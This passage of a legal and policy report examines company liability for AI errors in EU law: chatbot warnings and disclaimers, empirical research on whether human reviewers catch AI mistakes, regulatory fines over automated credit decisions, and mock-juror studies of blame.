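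Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers access to compensation for such practices. In Germany, consumers can claim damages under § 9(2) of the Act against Unfair Competition if the company acted intentionally or negligently and the practice led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, such as repaying a loan early. The Hamm court's remarks about precautions could therefore matter for damages as well as injunctions. If a clinic should have expected questions about qualifications, a lender should have expected questions about fees, and failing to test for them looks negligent.

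The customer can also sue for breach of contract, because a lender must take reasonable care with information it gives to an existing borrower. In Germany, the lender must again prove that it was not at fault.

### How an error warning can reduce a claim

Suppose the customer pays a €600 early repayment fee and saves €350 in interest, and he proves that he would have kept the loan if the chatbot had answered correctly. His loss is €250, leaving aside what he might have earned on the money.

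The customer would be better off if the chatbot's answer were a binding promise, because he would not owe the fee. German courts interpret an automated message as a reasonable recipient would understand it. A clear statement that the chatbot only gives general information and cannot change the contract makes it harder for the customer to argue that the lender waived the fee. The statement does not excuse wrong information, but in this example it could limit the claim to €250 instead of €600.

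An error warning may reduce the claim further. Section 254 of the German Civil Code applies to claimants whose carelessness helped to cause a loss, as well as to those who fail to limit it. If a German court put a fifth of the blame on the customer, the lender would owe €200. French courts also reduce damages when the victim's fault helped to cause the damage.

The wording and position of the warning will affect that share. As with products, a specific warning should count for more than a general one. For example, the lender could display "I cannot see your contract. Your fee is in section 5." next to any answer about early repayment, with a link to the contract and a button that calls an employee. This would give the customer a reason to treat one source as more reliable than the other, which Moffatt lacked. Following the link would protect the customer from harm, and a customer who ignored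 it would have a weaker claim.

After the Hamm ruling, the lender should not expect a court to assume that the customer knew about AI's weaknesses. It should keep a record of the warning's text and of when the customer saw it. It should also avoid contradicting the warning elsewhere. A lender that advertises "instant, reliable answers about your loan" gives customers a good reason to ignore the small print, much as a doctor who vouches for a treatment undermines the leaflet in the box. (Warnings may also affect trust and sales, which is a separate matter from liability.)

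Even a good warning will not protect a lender that knows its chatbot is wrong from liability. If twenty customers have complained about the same answer, a careful lender would correct or block it. Aesthetify's filter did more to protect patients than any warning could have, and the clinic would have avoided a lawsuit if the filter had been in place from the start.

The builder whom the chatbot falsely described as insolvent never saw the warning, so the lender can't reduce his damages by arguing that the person who asked should have checked. Under § 824 of the German Civil Code, someone who spreads a false statement of fact that endangers another person's credit can be liable for the financial loss if they should have known it was false. The warning may still help the builder if it prompts the person who asked to check the insolvency register before cancelling a job.

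The lender needs to tell people in the builder's position where to report a false statement and who will deal with it. A quick correction limits the loss. Once the builder has complained, the lender will find it much harder to argue that it could not have known the statement was false.

### When silence is the breach

Leaving out a warning can itself create liability. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from withholding or obscuring material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if doing so is likely to change that decision. A lender that knows its chatbot often confuses two types of loan but does not tell customers risks breaching this rule, even if it displays the AI notice that Article 50 requires.

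In June 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

An error warning can therefore fulfil a duty as well as reduce damages, but it only addresses a complaint about omitted information. If the chatbot makes a false statement about the fee, the customer can still complain about that statement, and the UPC ruling suggests that a general invitation to check elsewhere will not stop the statement from being misleading.

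### Why disclaimers seldom work

The EU's Unfair Terms Directive limits how far a lender can rely on a clause such as "We are not liable for the chatbot's answers" against consumers. A standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, and a court cannot rewrite it into a milder, lawful version.

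The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair. Three of them are relevant here:

- excluding liability for a consumer's death or injury;
- inappropriately limiting the consumer's rights when the company performs its contract badly;
- limiting the company's duty to honour commitments that its agents have made.

It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as an agent for the last of these, since it is not a person. The clause on bad performance gives the customer a more reliable argument.

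National law is stricter. In German consumer contracts, standard terms cannot exclude liability for injury caused by negligence or for other damage caused by gross negligence. German courts also do not let a company exclude liability for breaching an essential contractual duty through ordinary negligence. French law bans terms that remove or reduce a consumer's right to compensation when a business breaches any of its obligations. A disclaimer copied from an American website is likely to fail in both countries.

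A company has more freedom to define its service than to exclude liability for it. The lender can limit the chatbot to branch opening hours and general product information, say so clearly, and have it pass questions about individual contracts to an employee. But courts look at what the chatbot actually does. If it readily answers questions about individual fees, few judges will accept a term stating that it is "for entertainment only".

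An invalid disclaimer can also leave the company worse off than having none. Consumer associations can seek an injunction against an unfair term even if no customer has lost money through it. If the term misleads customers about their rights, it may be an unfair commercial practice as well. Some customers will believe the disclaimer and not pursue valid claims, which is the only way it might save the company money.

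The disclaimer has no effect on the builder, who never agreed to the lender's terms. Even if he had, French courts would not enforce it against him, because a company cannot exclude in advance its liability for fault under Article 1240 of the Civil Code.

Disclaimers are more effective between businesses. The software company can often limit what it owes the lender for a faulty chatbot, although German courts apply many of the same controls to standard terms in business contracts. A lender that accepts such a limit may have to pay its customers in full and recover only part of the money from the software company.

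## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Human oversight helps a company under every legal route only if reviewers prevent harm. Researchers can test whether they do by planting errors in an AI system's output, or by using a system that makes errors on its own, and counting how often people correct them. Most of these experiments involve doctors or online volunteers, but one large study recruited bankers.

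Reviewers also overturn correct outputs, so counting only the errors they fix overstates the benefit of review. If a loan officer approves ten creditworthy applicants whom the software had wrongly refused, but refuses fifteen whom it had rightly approved, five more applicants are wrongly refused than if the officer had not intervened.

### What a person adds on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of the AI in them is older than today's language models. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly the loan officer's position.

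The table gives their results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Performance of people with AI | *g* |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
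| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helps people, but when an AI system is better than they are, the combination tends to do worse than the AI alone. In one of the experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people with the AI's advice managed 69%. Per 1,000 reviews, people introduced 40 more mistakes than they corrected. An experiment of the same design with photographs of birds had the opposite result. The AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

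For a lender, this is an argument for giving the officer a narrow job. Scoring software may well predict repayment better than an officer does, in which case second-guessing the score will probably do harm. But an officer can check whether the software read a payslip correctly. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this, and their average gain (0.22) was too uncertain to show that it helps.

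Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages cannot tell a particular lender whether its own officers help.

### Bankers and a discriminatory system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment closer to the loan case. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to receive a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a lending game or done timed arithmetic, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

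About a third of the professionals decided without recommendations. Another third received recommendations from a system that used gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a system that ignored both. The software was a random forest, a statistical method about twenty years old at the time. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told the people using the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

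Professionals who used the discriminatory system followed it just as often as others followed the fair system. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, whereas those with the discriminatory system favoured men. That system also biased their choices against Italian applicants. These reviewers discriminated even though they had a warning, an explanation and complete freedom to override the system. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

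The professionals often overrode the system, though. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. Frequent overrides may help a lender show that a person really made the decisions, but they are not evidence that those decisions were good.

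In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment was artificial because participants couldn't phone an applicant or ask for another document, and only a few euros were at stake. The experiment is better evidence that reviewers can let discrimination through than of how often they do in a real bank.

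### A scan study in which review worked

A study of knee scans by Wang and colleagues (2023) found that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI, but its other figures are much more encouraging. The study is often cited as evidence against human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, for example, treats the 45.5% figure as a case of Article 14 of the AI Act failing in practice.

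Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 patients' scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI was an image-recognition network with a design from 2015. The researchers showed the clinicians examples of its mistakes beforehand, told them not to rely on it completely, and displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis.

The clinicians were more accurate with the AI than either the clinicians or the AI alone. They were right 96.4% of the time with it, compared with 87.2% for the clinicians alone and about 90.9% for the AI alone. The last figure is calculated from the study's breakdown of all 8,000 assisted diagnoses.

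| Clinician's final diagnosis | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.3% | 6.1% |
| Wrong | 0.6% | 3.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the clinicians reached the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time. The same clinicians made about 1,020 errors without the AI and 290 with it. The 45.5% figure refers to 132 of those 290 errors.

Those 132 cases still matter because in each one a clinician who had been right without the AI adopted its wrong answer. Both specialists and novices did this. Twenty of the clinicians were interviewed afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. A lender therefore cannot rely on asking its officers to find out whether they have automation bias.

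*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse when AI suggestions were wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

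The knee clinicians had seen the AI fail before they started, whereas the radiologists had only seen it succeed. This may explain part of the gap, although their tasks also differed. A loan officer who starts work with reliable software is in a similar position to the radiologists.

### Trials with language models

Language models can give convincing reasons for wrong answers. They can also perform better than the people who check them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, half of them with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though the model on its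 own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

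The errors made the physicians less accurate, but the physicians did not always copy them. The group given some flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the first group was still right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so some never saw the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much worse the physicians would have done without the course.

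*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce over-reliance on AI advice. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a score for how far to trust the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

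The reviewer's experience also affects the result. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Less experienced reviewers may therefore benefit most from AI but also depend most on its accuracy.

These trials used written cases rather than patients, and half of the cases contained errors, a far higher rate than a company would tolerate in a product. The trials are still the most relevant evidence for a lender whose software writes a paragraph explaining each refusal.

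### Why reviewers miss errors

People search less carefully for things they seldom find. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This is a problem for human oversight because AI errors become rarer as the software improves, which makes them harder for a reviewer to spot. Experiments that plant errors in a third or half of cases may therefore overstate how alert reviewers would be at work.

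Reviewers are more likely to miss errors under time pressure. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in recruitment, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the system's output. But companies often buy AI to save the time that verification takes. If a company plans for a hundred seconds per file, reviewers who check carefully will miss their targets.

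Plausible explanations do little to help reviewers catch AI errors and can make it harder. In a survey experiment with clinicians in 13 US states in 2022 and 2023, described in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, some participants saw image-based explanations of a deliberately biased model's predictions. A doctor who was not involved in the research pointed out in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that the explanations did not significantly reduce the damage to diagnostic accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference on average. An explanation shows how the system reached its answer from the data it had, so a loan officer may read a coherent account of why €420 a month is too little to repay the loan.

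To check the software's output, the officer needs the payslip or another independent source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check independently. This probably explains some of the success of the knee study, where the clinicians could see the scan throughout.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for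 part of the fall, but if the effect is real, it appeared within months. A loan officer who has only confirmed recommendations for two years might similarly struggle to assess an application when the software fails.

### Does oversight make bad systems respectable?

Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than having no such rules. The rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green found little evidence for this. In his view, the rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms that would otherwise look too dangerous, and avoid responsibility when these cause harm. He would instead require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommends relying on human overseers only where evidence shows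 that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". The term "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that makes a system sound safe by mentioning a person without showing what that person achieves. A robot's control system contains a loop because its sensors report the result of each movement and the operator can correct the next one. Most decision systems lack this feedback. For example, a loan officer who confirms a refusal never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so the officer cannot get better at spotting wrong refusals.

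That point about feedback is the strongest part of the paper, and its use of statistics is weaker. Wilson and colleagues infer from the work of Vaccaro and colleagues that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that work measured the losses against the AI working alone. Compared with people working alone, people with AI gained most when the AI was better than they were (*g* = 0.74). A better model can therefore improve decisions even if the reviewer contributes less.

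Human review also has benefits besides accuracy. A loan applicant can explain to an officer why her income dipped, while scoring software may have no field for that. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Article 14 of the AI Act also goes further than the policies Green criticised by requiring that oversight can be effective, but Green's objection still applies if nobody checks whether it is.

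### What improves review

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) surveyed literature reviews on how to improve human checking of AI output and found that they mostly recommended remedies without assessing how well these worked. The evidence for individual remedies is uneven.

Training alone looks like a weak safeguard against AI errors, given how much the performance of the physicians in Pakistan fell even after a 20-hour course. It may help people more with using good advice than with catching errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they also receive AI training.

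The evidence for interface design is stronger, provided that the screen shows reviewers which cases to distrust. The traffic light in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial did this by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Other AI systems thus found the suspicious cases, and the physicians decided what to do about them. This works less well if all the models make the same mistake, so a lender should buy its checking tool and its scoring tool from suppliers that use different underlying models.

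Another approach is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of uncertain outputs in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that withholding those outputs would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but did not test this on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), also a simulation, found that withholding predictions helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

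Reviewers can also commit to a view before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, volunteers judged the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than volunteers who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. A company should expect the same from its staff. A loan officer could enter the income from the payslip before the score appears, which takes seconds and would automatically expose the missing digit.

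Planted test cases come from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they noticed. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short periods of frequent targets with feedback improved detection when targets became rare again. Nobody has shown that this improvement carries over to loan files. But planted cases address two causes of failure, the rarity of errors and the lack of feedback, and show how many of them reviewers catch.

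### How a company could prove that its oversight works

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias only by requiring that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this appears to be the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat the rule as a duty to print a notice. The knee study and the Joint Research Centre's experiment both suggest that a notice would not be enough, since participants in both had received a warning.

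Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of Article 14. Because it requires effective oversight, they think providers should have to check whether their measures make reviewers aware of automation bias. Article 14 names only the provider, although the deployer controls the reviewers' workload, training and selection. They therefore propose reading it together with Article 26, so that deployers must address the causes of automation bias they control. No court has ruled on either point, since the duties do not apply yet.

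The Act does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this omission gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage too many overrides, which harms deployers and the people whose cases reviewers then get wrong. The bankers who earned less by ignoring good recommendations show that this mistake does real harm. In medical imaging, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues consider it more harmful than accepting wrong output (*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 2024).

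Automation bias is difficult for either side in a lawsuit to prove after the event. A single refusal rarely shows why the officer confirmed it, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, instructions and time stamps. Sometimes people disagree about what the right output was. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, a provider of recruitment software promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer could reasonably call that unfair or attribute the gap to a single candidate.

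A company that wants evidence in advance can use a checklist or an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two methods in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* With a checklist, the company checks whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is easy but shows only that the arrangements exist. An experiment measures whether reviewers detect and correct bad outputs, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not hold in another setting. They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

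It helps to first write down what the reviewer should prevent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, gives a recruitment example in which the risk is that the system rates applicants as less suitable than they are. For the lender, the equivalent risk is refusing people who can afford the loan.

The lender could then test its officers with invented applications. Some would contain a planted error, such as an income figure with a missing digit, and others would have correct recommendations. The officers would know that some applications are invented, but not which ones. In Germany the works council would normally have to agree, because the test monitors employees by technical means.

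Testing officers on more files with planted errors gives a more precise estimate of how many they catch. If they catch 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. The lender should also count how often officers overturn correct recommendations, because even a low rate can cancel out the benefit of review. Suppose the software gets 20 of every 1,000 applications wrong and officers fix 14 of them. If they also wrongly overturn 14 of the other 980, an error rate of less than 1.5%, there are as many wrong decisions as there would be without review.

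In a fault-based claim, a good result is better evidence of due care than a training certificate. A bad result is useful only if the lender acts on it, because otherwise the lender has documented that it knew its safeguard did not work.

Langer and colleagues do not say how often a company should repeat such tests, for example after each software update or change of staff. A small lender may not have a hundred suitable files or anyone who can design the experiment. The AI system's provider could prepare the files once for all its customers, but each lender would still have to run the test with its own officers and under its own workload.

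## Whether regulators, jurors and insurers reward oversight

Even good reviewers miss some errors, so a company also needs to know whether having reviewers leads to more lenient treatment when they do. The evidence is patchy. Data protection authorities have lowered fines for companies that repaired their processes and cooperated. In experiments, mock jurors judged doctors harshly for having disagreed with an AI system. The best-known new insurance exclusions for AI apply even if a human reviewed the output.

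### How authorities set fines

Article 99(7) of the EU AI Act, in *Chapter XII*, lists what an authority must consider when it sets a fine, including how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, what the company did to reduce the harm, and its cooperation with the authority. The authority must also consider the company's "degree of responsibility", taking into account its technical and organisational measures.

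Human oversight is an organisational measure, so a lender could ask authorities to count it in the lender's favour. But if the breach is a lack of effective oversight, the same criterion counts against the lender. No decision shows how authorities will weigh this, because Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet.

Article 83(2) of the GDPR contains similar criteria, and authorities have used them since 2018. One criterion, the "degree of responsibility", refers to measures for security and data protection by design. Having a loan officer compare incomes with payslips is arguably such a measure, because data protection by design includes keeping personal data accurate.

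The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on fines in 2022. Under the draft, an authority asks whether the company "did what it could be expected to do", according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. It also considers how quickly and effectively the company limited the damage to the people affected.

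DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the draft guidelines on GDPR fines gave credit for precautions only where a company had gone "above and beyond" its duties. It wanted the guidelines to accept that compliance alone could lower a fine in exceptional cases. The European Data Protection Board adopted the final guidelines on 24 May 2023 (Digital Policy Alert, *EDPB Guidelines 04/2022 on the Calculation of Administrative Fines Under the GDPR*). A lender would be wise to assume that review the law already requires will not lower a fine.

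Precautions can matter more to whether an authority may fine the company at all. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a GDPR fine requires an intentional or negligent breach. A lender can argue that it was not negligent if it tested its officers and acted on the results, but it can hardly claim that it didn't know its review was ineffective if the officers confirm every refusal in seconds.

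### Fines over automated decisions

The clearest recent example is a €492,000 fine against a financial company, announced by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the decisions when the customers asked why.

The company then cooperated fully and made considerable efforts to improve how it handled such requests. The authority treated this as a substantial mitigating factor, and the company accepted the fine. The announcement does not give the size of the reduction in the fine.

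The company was fined for its poor explanations, not for lacking a human reviewer. If an officer had really decided each application, the specific duty to explain automated decisions would not have applied. Oversight would therefore have prevented the breach, whereas the company's later improvements only lowered the fine.

In the same announcement, the authority reported a €195,000 fine against a retailer that had repeatedly responded late to people exercising their data protection rights after receiving postal advertising. Thomas Fuchs, the authority's head, said that systematic failures to respond call for a noticeable penalty, particularly where people cannot see how a system works. This suggests that using opaque software may count against a company, but the two amounts do not prove it, since fines also depend on turnover and the seriousness of the breach.

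In a similar case in 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for not explaining why software had rejected a credit card application, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports. The authority counted the deliberate design of the application process against the bank, but gave the bank credit for admitting the breach and for having already changed its processes.

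Authorities also give this kind of credit in cases that do not involve AI. The EDPB describes a €900,000 fine in Hamburg for a company that had kept a six-digit number of personal records without a legal basis, some for five years after it should have deleted them. The fine was comparatively low because the company cooperated. A lender whose fine is reduced for cooperating with an investigation should therefore not treat the reduction as credit for human oversight.

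In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest decisions by its algorithms, including decisions that excluded them from work. In 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million, again partly over these safeguards. Both fines covered several breaches, so it is unclear how much the missing human review added.

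No authority in these cases lowered the fine because a person had checked the software's output before it took effect. A lender that has already made a mistake can best reduce its fine by quickly reversing wrongful refusals, explaining them and fixing the cause. This also helps applicants who can still use the loan.

The same repairs may achieve less in a civil court, where they did not spare Aesthetify an injunction.

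### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

To study how people assign liability, researchers have given volunteers a short account of a case and asked them to judge it. Most of these studies come from the United States, where juries decide many claims for damages, and most concern doctors.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, wrote four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. In March 2020, US adults each read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision as hers. A higher rating meant a lower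 risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They collected the responses in 2023 and 2024. The table groups both sets of average ratings by the dose the patient received.

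| Dose and AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI recommended it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI recommended the unusual one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, AI recommended it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, AI recommended the standard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

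(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023, it raised the rating by only 0.42 points among US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues consider this a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size.

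These results complicate the expectation that a human reviewer will protect against liability. A reviewer is useful because they can disagree with the software, but participants tended to judge doctors more harshly when the doctors had disagreed with the AI and the patient was harmed. Doctors who want to avoid liability therefore have a reason to agree with the AI, in addition to any automation bias.

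The patient suffered harm in every version, though, so the experiments tested only decisions that turned out badly. A doctor who rejects dangerous advice and protects the patient does not face that lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues accept that a high enough risk of harm should outweigh the legal incentive to follow the AI.

### Missing what the AI found

A team at Brown University led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird tested a case closer to the missed tumour. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the team's two experiments, in which participants decided whether a radiologist who missed a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682) had met the duty of care.

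Some also learned the AI's error rate. If the AI had missed the abnormality too, they learned that 1% of the scans it cleared were abnormal. If it had found the abnormality, they learned that half the scans it flagged were false alarms.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
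| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of scans it cleared were abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half its flags were false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. The AI's agreement alone did not significantly help the radiologist.

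Information about error rates helped more, especially in the brain bleed case. A radiologist who ignores a flag looks less careless if half of all flags are wrong. A hospital should therefore ask its provider for measured error rates and keep them with its oversight records. These rates are evidence for a court rather than disclosure to users, and the experiments give no reason to think that a general notice to patients would have the same effect.

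The radiologist's workflow also affected how people judged a missed diagnosis. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

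This is the best experimental evidence that a particular form of oversight lowers the risk of being held liable. The patient suffered the same injury either way, so the effect on liability was separate from any effect on harm. The result also supports a design that helps people resist wrong suggestions. But the double reading combined an independent judgement with a second look, so the experiment cannot show which one influenced the participants. If it was the second look, letting the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI might reduce liability just as much.

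### Who gets the blame when a person supervises

None of these experiments compared a supervised AI system with an unsupervised one, since a doctor always made the decision. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) came closer to that comparison in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They gave 3,315 US residents accounts of harm in medicine or war caused by a person, an AI program or a robot. The accounts described the person, program or robot as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous".

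In a study by Lima and colleagues, participants held the supervisor more responsible, and others connected with the AI, such as its manufacturer, less responsible, when the AI was supervised than when it was autonomous. Supervision therefore moved blame towards the supervisor, which may help a provider but does little for a lender that employs the supervisor. The study covered responsibility and punishment, not how much compensation anyone should pay.

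*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* similarly reports that participants blamed drivers who were supposed to supervise a partly automated car, even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Of the 250 participants, 201 never or rarely drove such a car, so opinions may change as the cars become more familiar.

Some people also blame the software, although it can't pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US mock jurors to divide fault in cases such as a faked kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that it could not legally be at fault, they had to divide all the fault among the victim, the user and the company deploying the AI. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI,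 depending on the method of calculation.

If European judges reacted the same way, companies might more easily get damages reduced for a customer's own carelessness. The experiment did not test whether a warning or a human reviewer changes how people assign blame.

### What carries over to European courts

Professional judges decide most civil claims in the EU, so the ratings of American volunteers are a poor guide to what a European claim is worth. Judges usually have to give reasons that a higher court can review. Knowing the outcome can still influence them, but a doctor's disagreement with the computer would be a weak reason on its own.

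The German physicians in the 2026 experiment are more relevant because German courts appoint independent medical experts in malpractice cases, and their opinions are often decisive. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore asked physicians from four university hospitals to imagine being such an expert.

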